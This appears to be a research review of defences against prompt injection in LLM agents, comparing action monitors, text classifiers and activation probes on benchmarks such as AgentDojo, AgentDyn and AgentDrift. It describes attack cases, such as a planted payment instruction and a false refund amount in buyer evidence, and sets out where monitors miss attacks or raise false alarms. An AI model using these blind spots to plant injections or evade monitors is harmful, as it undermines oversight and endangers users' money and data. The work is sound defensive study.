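When a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list, support ticket or invoice, monitors have to distinguish the legitimate instructions in it from any that an attacker planted.

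MELON can't do this, because it removes the user's request, which is the only thing that makes these instructions legitimate. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, and the file says which account to pay. In the original run, the agent reads the file and sends the money. In the masked run, the agent finds the same payment instruction and follows it. The calls match, so MELON raises a false alarm.

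With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks (9.3%), all of this kind. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, since the user has told the agent to obey text that nobody has checked. That is a fair point, because an attacker could have changed the account number. But the user did ask for the payment, and a detector that stops it is hard to use. The false-positive rate also depends on how common such tasks are, and they are rare in AgentDojo. An agent that only carries out requests in support tickets could trigger an alarm in most sessions.

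Task Shield's definitions allow for such tasks. If the user says "complete my to-do list" and the list includes paying the electricity bill, the payment contributes to the user's goal and passes the check. But an item that an attacker has added to the list may pass for the same reason. Jia and colleagues did not measure this case separately.

AgentWatcher relies on its second rule, and users can add more specific rules. If the task is to read an email from Alice, a rule can exempt instructions in that email, but this would fail if an attacker took over Alice's account.

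Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentDyn*, the best test of this problem, because existing benchmarks contain few helpful instructions from third parties. Each of its 60 tasks, which cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a request to log in before paying. They tested ten defences, though not AlignmentCheck, Task Shield or MELON. A GPT-4o agent completed 53.3% of the tasks without a defence, but at most 30% with any defence that kept attack success below 5%.

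AgentWatcher did much better when its developers ran it on AgentDyn. No attacks succeeded, compared with 37.8% against undefended GPT-4o, and the agent completed 48.3% of the tasks, which was three tasks fewer than with no defence. This is the strongest evidence so far that a monitor can handle legitimate instructions. However, the test used one older model and a standard attack, and Wang and colleagues say that benign instructions can be inherently hard to distinguish from malicious ones.

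Another option is to give the monitor a description of the agent's purpose. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) does this with an "intent profile" drawn from company policy, the agent's role and its configuration. A profile could state that a support agent acts on tickets but never changes payment details. On more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, a detector with such a profile had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.909 for AlignmentCheck. But the profile also lists the tools the agent may use and the conditions for using them, so it is a kind of baseline that someone has to update when the tools change.

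### Attacks that stay inside the task

All four designs look for an agent that has started doing something other than what the user asked. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) instead studies attacks that change how the agent does its assigned task. In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives the authorised refund as $1,074.99. If the agent believes the buyer, it issues a refund, as the user wanted, but for too much.

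The buyer's statement contains no instruction, so Zhang and colleagues define an injection as text that tries to influence a decision its source has no right to make. This definition also distinguishes attacks from legitimate instructions, because it depends on who may make the decision, not on how the text is phrased. However, the user or the system must specify which source decides what, as the requests in this benchmark do.

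The benchmark has 90 such cases, which the team ran with five agent models. A defence that checks each call against a policy for the task only reduced the attack success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%. The team did not test the four designs described here, but most of them would probably perform poorly too. A refund contributes to the user's goal, so Task Shield would probably allow it. A false statement about the authorised amount contains no instruction for the model to carry out, so MELON's masked run may produce no call to match. AgentWatcher's judge would at least read the buyer's claim, but its first rule concerns text that gives instructions.

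### A comparison on a recent model

Blocking the standard attacks is now weak evidence that a defence works. *AgentDyn* suggests that developers have probably trained newer models on those attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) supports this. On the existing test cases it selected, no attack succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defence.

The study then generated new cases with a wider range of properties. On these, 17.5% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 20% with MELON. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 cases. If so, MELON let through one more attack than no defence, which could easily be chance. CaMeL, which controls how untrusted data can reach tool calls, allowed 2.5% of attacks, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions before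 the agent reads them, allowed 7.5% of attacks and kept task completion at 90%.

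## Experiments on reading tool outputs and model activations

An action monitor can judge a call only after the agent proposes it. A detector can act one step earlier by reading the text a tool has just returned, or the internal state of the agent's model as it processes that text. Neither method needs a record of the agent's past behaviour, but both learn from labelled examples, so a change of tool or model can still make them outdated.

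### What one false alarm costs

Most text detectors are small classifiers, with roughly 70 million to 600 million parameters, trained on texts labelled as injections or as harmless. The classifier gives each tool output a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, often 0.5, the software either drops the output or stops the task and asks a person.

PIGuard flagged the harmless "Password updated." message in a task where the user asked the agent to change a password and pay a bill. Without that message, the agent gets no confirmation that the password changed, and the task fails even if the detector passes every other output. Liu therefore counts a harmless task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's tool outputs.

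PIGuard (2025) flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, enough to block 59.8% of the tasks. Tasks have 3.5 outputs on average, so if the false alarms were independent, they would block about 71% of tasks. The actual figure is lower, probably because the false alarms are concentrated in certain tasks.

### Fifteen detectors on replayed tool outputs

Liu tested fifteen classifiers released between 2023 and 2026 and two general-purpose language models acting as judges. Each judge received the user's request and one tool output, and had to decide whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for.

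AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 user tasks. Liu ran these calls without any attacks or a language model and saved the 339 outputs, which are therefore certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attack text in every place the benchmark allows, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean version. Liu had first tried the simpler method of searching the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo adds line breaks to long text, so every output containing one of the attacks was labelled harmless.

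Applying the same procedure to τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu inserted some into product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. The third test was BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks but no tool calls.

To compare the detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark and measured recall at that threshold. This slightly favours the detectors, because anyone deploying one would have to choose the threshold in advance. The first two columns of figures below use the default threshold instead.

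| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Recall on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
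| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it detected 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. With the threshold raised to reduce false alarms to 1%, it detected almost none of the injections. This drop is hard to infer from PIGuard's AUROC of 0.83.

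Liu compared the detectors' rankings across benchmarks using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was 0.67 for false-positive rates and 0.28 for recall. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, the correlation for recall was 0.01. A team that tests detectors on one set of tool outputs can therefore learn something about how their false-positive rates will compare on another set, but much less about how their recall will compare.

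Developers who chose PIGuard could cite published evidence. According to Liu, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a November 2025 comparison from Mozilla.ai, concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively, based on tests with BIPIA's emails and tables. But it warned that none of the models it tested was built for risks specific to agents.

Prompt Guard 2 is the classifier that screens text in LlamaFirewall. Meta's *prompt guard* page describes a larger version for several languages and a smaller one mainly for English, both trained on a large collection of known attacks. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks on Meta's private data at a 1% false-positive rate. On AgentDojo, the larger version caught 69.4% at the same false-positive rate.

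Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, but at a 1% false-positive rate, most of its alerts would be false if injections were rare. It may do better at its default threshold, where it flagged none of the 339 harmless outputs, although a sample of that size is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%.

### The form of the input

The developers of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs published enough about their training data for Liu to search it for overlap with the benchmarks. PIGuard's data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were not among these inputs but came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of email and table.

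PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those carrying one of the other nine, so training on the attack's words did not help once the surrounding text was different. The search of Horizon-Labs's training data found no overlap with any of the benchmarks. Horizon-Labs had trained its detector on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, which have the same form as the test inputs. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. The search could find only exact copies, so it may have missed reworded ones.

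When an agent's tools change, a new output format can therefore matter as much as a new attack. A calendar tool might switch from plain sentences to structured records with field names. A detector trained on prose could then flag harmless appointments or miss planted instructions, even if attackers had changed nothing. The password message, a bare confirmation formatted unlike ordinary prose, is a small example.

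Liu changed the format of some tool outputs while keeping their contents, but did not update any real tools. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in recall. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and changing that label from "other" to "tool result" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. A team could make such changes with little effort, but they don't fix a detector trained on the wrong kind of input. With the field names removed and the threshold set for 1% false positives, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections.

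*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a more extreme case of the same problem. A detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style had an F1 score of 1.000 on a synthetic benchmark released with it, but 0.000 on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections.

Giving a small classifier the user's request did not help in Liu's tests. Sheltron's AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its recall at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's developers don't document this use, which may explain the result. All the detectors except PIGuard missed most of the BIPIA attacks that ask for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best caught 39%, and the rest caught at most 20%. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, so recall would probably be lower against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

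### How an activation probe works

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and updates the list at every layer. These numbers are the model's activations, or hidden states. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the text.

To train a probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the model and saves the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the input. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per example, written as a vector h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

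$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

For example, if h had only two numbers, (2, −1), weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a constant of −1 would give a total of 1.1, or a 75% probability of an injection. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe adds very little computation because the model computes its activations anyway, but running it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

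*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2024) introduced TaskTracker, an early probe for detecting prompt injection. It records the model's activations after the user's request and again after the external text, then classifies the difference, on the assumption that an instruction in the text changes what the model is preparing to do. A linear classifier trained on data without malicious instructions had an AUROC above 0.99 on six models when tested on data that contained them. The team made the examples by inserting tasks into paragraphs from question-answering datasets, so the result is weak evidence that the probe works on tool outputs.

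### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested whether probes like this learn to recognise attacks or just the datasets that the attacks come from. The study combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts included injections, harmful requests and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Six datasets contained only malicious texts and five contained only harmless ones, so a probe could classify the texts in those datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

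In ordinary cross-validation, texts from every dataset appear in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with holding out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out. The table gives the AUROC for probes on four models.

| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
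| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A separate classifier used Llama's activations to identify which dataset a text came from, with 89% accuracy. Some datasets contained only harmless texts and others only malicious ones, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Fomin still found a gap of 12.5 percentage points when using only datasets that contained both.

One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from the company Enron. The probe on Llama wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails it was tested on when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The two tests used different samples of the emails. An organisation that connects its own mailbox to an agent is closer to the second case.

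Results on InjecAgent, a held-out dataset of injections in tool responses, also depended on the model. The probe on Llama detected 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 points.

Tested on whole datasets held out of its training, the probe on Llama caught 53.1% of indirect injections with a false-positive rate of 3.7%, while Prompt Guard 2, a text classifier, caught 37.3% with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Fomin reports that the probe also caught more injections when the false-positive rates were matched.

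### Probes on agents

Probes have since done well on agents' own runs. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes predicted whether the latest tool output contained an injection, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it. They were trained on two of AgentDojo's four environments. In the hardest test, which used the other two environments with new attacks and agent instructions, AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979. This is encouraging for agents that gain tools, because the environments have different tasks and tools, but the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer for each model.

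The same team found that a model can carry a strong internal signal of an injection and still follow the injected instructions. They therefore used the probe to decide when to insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On a difficult set of attacks, these warnings cut the success rate against Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero.

A high AUROC doesn't always show what a probe has learned. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied a web agent that reads screenshots, some of which had a malicious banner added. Their probe separated these from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. When they compared the malicious banners with banners that looked the same but contained scrambled letters, the AUROC was 0.489, no better than guessing. The probe may have learned to detect banners rather than malicious text. With only 20 screenshots of each kind, the probe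 could still have a moderate ability to tell the two kinds of banner apart.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes only on harmless AgentDojo runs and tested them on attacked ones. The labels recorded whether the agent's tool calls matched the correct ones, so the probes were trained to detect wrong actions rather than injections. The two don't always occur together, since an agent can make a wrong call without being attacked or the right call just after reading an attack.

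The researchers used three models and four conditions: harmless runs, prompt injection, tool poisoning and "system override". Each probe read the last layer's activations just before the agent wrote its tool call. The researchers split the tasks into five groups and tested each probe only on tasks it had not been trained on. They compared the probe with three simple measures of the model's uncertainty: entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens; the average probability of the tokens in the call; and, when the model generated the call four times, the share of versions that disagreed with the most common one.

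Each cell below gives the probe's AUROC, followed by that of entropy.

| Model | Harmless | Prompt injection | Tool poisoning | System override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.711 / 0.733 | 0.621 / 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.642 / 0.799 | 0.575 / 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 / 0.736 | 0.702 / 0.763 | 0.731 / 0.759 | 0.431 / 0.758 |

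Entropy scored higher than the probe in every cell, although most of the differences could be due to chance. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Bhandari and Lingthep found a significant difference only for Qwen2.5-14B under system override, where all three uncertainty measures beat the probe. The probe's AUROC there was 0.431, so it tended to rank correct calls as riskier than wrong ones.

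Prompt injection itself had little effect on the probes' scores, which were already low on harmless runs. The small training set, 1,027 steps across the three models, may partly explain the low scores. The results don't conflict with those of Dong and colleagues, whose probes were trained on labelled attacks and had the easier task of detecting that an injection was present.

### Why a new model needs a new probe

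Each weight in a probe corresponds to a specific activation in one model. Another model may have a different number of activations, so the old weights can't be applied, or it may represent the same information in a different direction.

Smaller updates to a model can also damage a probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models for tasks such as recognising harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with less precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most about 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the activations usually still contained the information but represented it differently. None of the probes was trained to detect prompt injection.

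A probe's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can also rise while its AUROC stays the same. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, the order of the scores doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC, but more harmless inputs reach the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports this problem in probes for harmful requests after real model updates. In the worst case the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUROC in the main tests changed by more than 0.006. If the false-positive rate of a probe on tool outputs rose that much, the probe would stop 56% of harmless sessions with five outputs instead of 5%, assuming that errors are independent and one flag stops a session.

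A model update can also make a detector miss more attacks. When Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false-positive rate fell, but recall also fell from 74% to 37%. A team that watched only for extra alarms would not notice this. Shire and Kim restored the intended false-positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold from the scores. This needs no new labelled attacks, but the stored prompts have to resemble current traffic, which they may not if the tools have changed as well.

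A probe trained on one model can sometimes be carried over to another. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran 600 ordinary sentences through an old and a new model and calculated a rotation that lines up the two sets of activations. On one safety test, the carried-over probe had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for a probe trained on the new model. On long documents with indirect injections, carried-over probes scored only 0.72 to 0.76. This was probably mostly due to the length of the documents, because probes trained directly on the new model with short texts scored only 0.77. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original examples are still available.

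Another option is to attach the probe to a separate model that never changes. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read runs produced by other agents, and a probe on its activations did about as well as probes trained on those agents' own models. An operator could then replace the agent's model and keep the detector, or monitor a closed model whose activations are unavailable. The operator would have to run a second model alongside the agent. All the runs came from AgentDojo, so the test varied the agent's model but not the format of its tool outputs.

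## Experiments that vary the attack rate, the tools and the benchmark

Most detector tests are easier than deployment because attacks are common, the tools are the same as in training, and the test runs come from the same collection as the training runs. In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues published a study that removes each of these advantages, using the same detectors throughout.

### An audit of eleven evaluations

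The team first audited eleven published evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, Agent-Sentry, DriftNet, MCPShield and LlamaFirewall. In test sets that mixed harmless and malicious runs, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four reported a measure such as AUROC that doesn't depend on a single threshold. Six had no test on a second benchmark or data source, and the other five had only a partial one. None tested a detector entirely on tools missing from its training data.

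Only Praetor's evaluation included attackers who adapt to the detector. Most of the others used fixed attacks, so their detection rates are best read as upper bounds. Abbasi and colleagues found the eleven works through targeted searches and say they may have missed others.

### The detectors

The team then trained five detectors on AgentDrift, the synthetic collection behind DriftNet:

- The behaviour detector uses ten general features of a trace, such as the number of calls, the variety of tools and the length of the tool outputs.
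- The combined detector adds a count of how often the trace calls each tool that appeared in training.
- The sequence detector is a small recurrent neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten general features.
- The embedding detector is a reimplementation of DriftNet, whose code is not public. It converts the full text of each step into a vector.
- The word detector uses the frequencies of words and word pairs in the whole trace, including the injected text. It serves as a check on how far wording alone separates the two classes.

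The behaviour, combined and word detectors are logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a probability. For each of the five detectors, the team chose the threshold that flagged 80% of the hijacked runs in the training data and did not adjust it on the test data.

The team also ran AlignmentCheck, the action monitor from LlamaFirewall, with its published prompt and no further training. One version used the open model Llama 3.3 70B and the other used the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5.5. The team applied both to recorded runs, without the rest of LlamaFirewall.

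The team built simple versions of most of these detectors, so the results compare different kinds of input and don't show how the published systems would score. The embedding detector is probably close to the original, DriftNet, since its F1 was 0.973 on new tasks, compared with 0.983 for DriftNet.

### When few sessions contain a hijack

The main test set had 831 hijacked runs and 825 harmless ones. Abbasi and colleagues calculated the precision at lower attack rates from the measured recall and false-positive rate, which is valid as long as only the attack rate changes. The table gives the results for a 2% attack rate. AlignmentCheck's rows use its own decision rule, which flags a run if AlignmentCheck classifies at least one action as misaligned.

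| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Word | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

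Despite its AUROC of 0.879, the combined detector would raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. In 1,000 sessions with 20 hijacks, it would catch about 15 hijacks and flag 188 harmless sessions, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of one in 1,000, only one alert in 250 would be real.

Choosing a better threshold would help only somewhat. At a 2% attack rate, the combined detector's precision averaged over all thresholds is 0.23 and the sequence detector's is 0.38, compared with about 0.02 for random scores. The word and embedding detectors scored almost perfectly on this test, but their results on a second benchmark suggest that this was due to the data.

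Text classifiers also lose precision when attacks are rarer. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors that screen single prompts. The best one they trained had an F1 of 0.988. Its precision would be 89% if one prompt in ten were an injection, 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000.

### Which harmless sessions the test contains

Precision also depends on how suspicious the harmless sessions look. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) distinguishes ordinary harmless sessions from hard negatives, which are legitimate but resemble an attack. In one hard negative, the user wants a summary of an email thread sent to two colleagues. One message in the thread asks the reader to forward a document to an audit address. That sounds like an injection, but the address belongs to the user's company, and the agent does only what the user asked. Hard negatives even fooled the language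 model that Pinjari and Saint-Germain used to check their data.

The combined detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of the hard negatives. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 sessions are hijacks and the detector flags about 15 of them. If all 980 harmless sessions are ordinary, it also raises about 116 false alerts, and precision is 11.7%. If all 980 are hard negatives, it raises about 379 false alerts, and precision is 3.9%. The 7.6% in the table comes from a test set in which 27% of the harmless runs were hard negatives. Only the share of hard negatives differs between the three cases.

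These figures exclude runs in which the agent resisted an injection. The combined detector flagged 21.8% of those runs. Those alerts would be false positives for a team looking only for hijacks, but might be useful to one that wants to know about every attack.

The mix of harmless sessions is likely to change whenever an agent gains a capability. If the email assistant starts handling invoices, many more of its harmless sessions will contain payment requests and urgent deadlines. Precision could then fall even if attackers behave as before.

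Adding hard negatives to the training data barely reduced false positives on prompts from other sources. Shire and Kim's best classifier flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31.4% of harmless prompts from public collections that touched on security or instructions. If one harmless prompt in ten were of that kind, the classifier's precision at an attack rate of one in 100 would fall from 43% to below 20%. Shire and Kim then retrained it with 419 more hard negatives they had written themselves. The false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on other hand-written prompts of the same sort, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. They did not test whether adding prompts from the public collections would have worked better.

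### What tool coverage measures

To study new tools, Abbasi and colleagues measured tool coverage, which here means the share of test calls that go to tools that appear in the harmless training traces. A team can calculate this from its own logs without labelling any attacks.

The measure counts calls, so a new tool that the agent rarely uses barely lowers it. It also identifies tools by name, so a renamed tool counts as new even if nothing else has changed, and a tool with rewritten code still counts as familiar if it keeps its name. High coverage is therefore no evidence that the tools behave as they did during training.

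Changes that didn't affect the tools did little harm to detection. Almost every AgentDrift test run shares its fictional user and company with some training run. When the team split the data so that training and test runs shared neither, none of 25 comparisons showed a clear drop in AUROC. New tasks made no clear difference either, but the tool-name features in MCPShield did much worse on new tasks. The results may differ because all the AgentDrift tasks in a domain, such as banking, share one set of tools, so a new task still has 100% coverage.

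### How rankings change as coverage falls

The team next lowered coverage, without changing anything else, by hiding a random share of the 103 tool names at test time. The detector then treated each hidden tool as unknown.

At full coverage, the combined detector scored 0.879 and the behaviour detector scored 0.830. The behaviour detector's score stayed the same at every coverage level because it has no input for specific tools. The combined detector's score fell to 0.853 at 78% coverage, matched the behaviour detector's at 48%, and fell to 0.787 with every name hidden. The sequence detector's score fell further. It was the highest of the three at full coverage, dropped below the combined detector's somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, and was the lowest with every name hidden.

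In a harder test, the team trained the detectors on four of AgentDrift's five domains and tested them on the fifth. The domains share no tools, so coverage was zero, and the tasks were also new. The table compares AUROC in the three conditions, with a range over the five domains in the last column. One row is for a version of the sequence detector trained with dropout.

| Detector | All tools known | All tool names hidden | New domain |
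|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.792–0.896 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.739–0.862 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.639–0.736 |
| Sequence with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.747–0.870 |
| Embedding | 0.998 | – | 0.904–0.959 |
| Word | 0.999 | – | 0.980–0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.765 | 0.829–0.925 |

Of the three detectors, the sequence detector scored highest on a standard test. In every new domain it scored lowest, the combined detector came second and the behaviour detector scored highest. A team that chose among them using a standard test would therefore have picked the worst one for an agent with new tools.

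AlignmentCheck did about as well in individual domains as overall, because it has no training data that could leave a domain out. But it relies on the meaning of tool names, and its score fell by 0.091 when the team hid them. It would have more trouble monitoring an agent whose tools have uninformative names.

The crossing near 50% is specific to these detectors and this dataset. When the team held out one AgentDojo environment at a time, the combined detector did not consistently fall below the behaviour detector. The behaviour detector's stability is also less impressive than it looks, because much of its signal came from the length of tool outputs. In AgentDrift, these outputs were shorter in hijacked runs than in harmless ones, apparently because of how the generating model wrote them. In AgentDojo, they were slightly longer in hijacked runs.

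### Why new tools reverse the rankings

The reversals came mainly from inputs that the detectors had never received in training.

Take the combined detector. Its software first rescales each tool count so that the average in the training data is zero, which turns a count of zero into a small negative number. Every training run called at least one familiar tool. In a new domain, no run does, so every count is zero and the tools contribute the same amount to every score. With z for the rescaled behaviour features, w for their weights and v for the weights on the tools, the score before conversion into a probability is

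$$w\cdot z + (v\cdot c + b)$$

Here c is the fixed set of rescaled values for a run with no familiar tools, and b is the detector's usual constant. The terms in the brackets are the same for every run, so the ranking depends only on the behaviour weights. But training had fitted those weights for use with the tool counts, and on their own they rank runs less well than the behaviour detector's weights.

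The fixed amount also causes false alarms. It added between 1.65 and 1.90 to every score, enough to raise a 50% probability of an attack to about 85%.

The sequence detector represents every unknown tool with the same token. That token never occurred in training, so the network learned no response to it. In new domains, the tool part of the network scored harmless runs 6.5 higher on average than it scored harmless runs in training, which is enough to raise a probability from 1% to 87%.

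Dropout on the tool inputs is a simple remedy. During training, the team replaced a random 20% of the tool names with the unknown token so that the network learned to handle it. This did not hurt performance when all the tools were known. As coverage fell from 100% to zero, the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% with dropout, but rose from 4.5% to 73.7% without it. In a deployment with a 2% attack rate, that rise would increase false alerts from about 44 to about 720 per 1,000 sessions.

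For the combined detector, the team added a second copy of the training data with every tool count set to zero. In new domains, the detector then ranked runs in almost the same order as the behaviour detector. Dropout therefore seems to make a detector rely on general behaviour when a tool is new, without giving it any information about what the tool does. Even with dropout, the sequence detector scored a little below the much simpler behaviour detector in all five new domains.

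### Why thresholds fail anyway

The embedding detector has no untrained input of this kind, because it reads a tool's name as ordinary text. It ranked runs well in every new domain, but its threshold was too low in some and too high in others. The false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6% in the medical domain, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% in web browsing. Recall fell from about 80% to 62% in email and 34.5% in banking. The detector's scores had shifted as a whole, up in some domains and down in others, as an activation probe's scores can after a model update.

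Abbasi and colleagues tried to correct the thresholds using 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain, choosing a threshold that produced the usual number of alerts. This lowered the combined detector's average false-positive rate in the new domains from between 50% and 72% to between 22% and 31%. When they assumed a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector's recall fell to between 12% and 27%. The method can restore the number of alerts, but a detector that ranks the new runs badly will still flag the wrong sessions.

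### Moving to a second benchmark

For the last test, the team ran the AgentDrift detectors on recorded AgentDojo runs by five models from 2024 and early 2025. Of these runs, 2,294 were hijacked and 392 were harmless. Only seven of the 67 AgentDojo tools also occur in AgentDrift, and coverage was 7.5%. As a control, the team trained detectors of the same designs on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others. The table gives the AUROC on AgentDojo.

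| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on other AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word | 0.520 | 0.996 |

No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing. The control shows that the inputs to at least the sequence, embedding and word detectors are useful on AgentDojo, so useless inputs don't explain those failures. The explanation is less clear for the behaviour detector, which was fairly weak even when trained on AgentDojo.

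The word detector helps explain what went wrong. In AgentDrift, the word "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless training runs but only 5% of hijacked ones. This difference has nothing to do with prompt injection and arose because the generating model used a different template for each category of run. Removing the digits or the names made almost no difference, because many other words also distinguish the categories.

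AgentDojo also contains a clue, five fixed phrases from its standard attack that appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and none of the harmless ones. A simple rule that looks for these phrases separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also appear in 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed, so a detector that learns them detects whether an attack is present, not whether the agent obeyed it. High scores on either benchmark, including those of published detectors such as DriftNet, may partly reflect clues like these.

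The drop from one benchmark to the other was between 0.26 and 0.48, much larger than the losses of roughly 0.08 to 0.17 that Fomin found when holding out whole datasets of prompts. But AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, and only AgentDrift's runs are synthetic. The study covers only this pair of benchmarks in one direction, so we can't tell from it which difference caused the drop.

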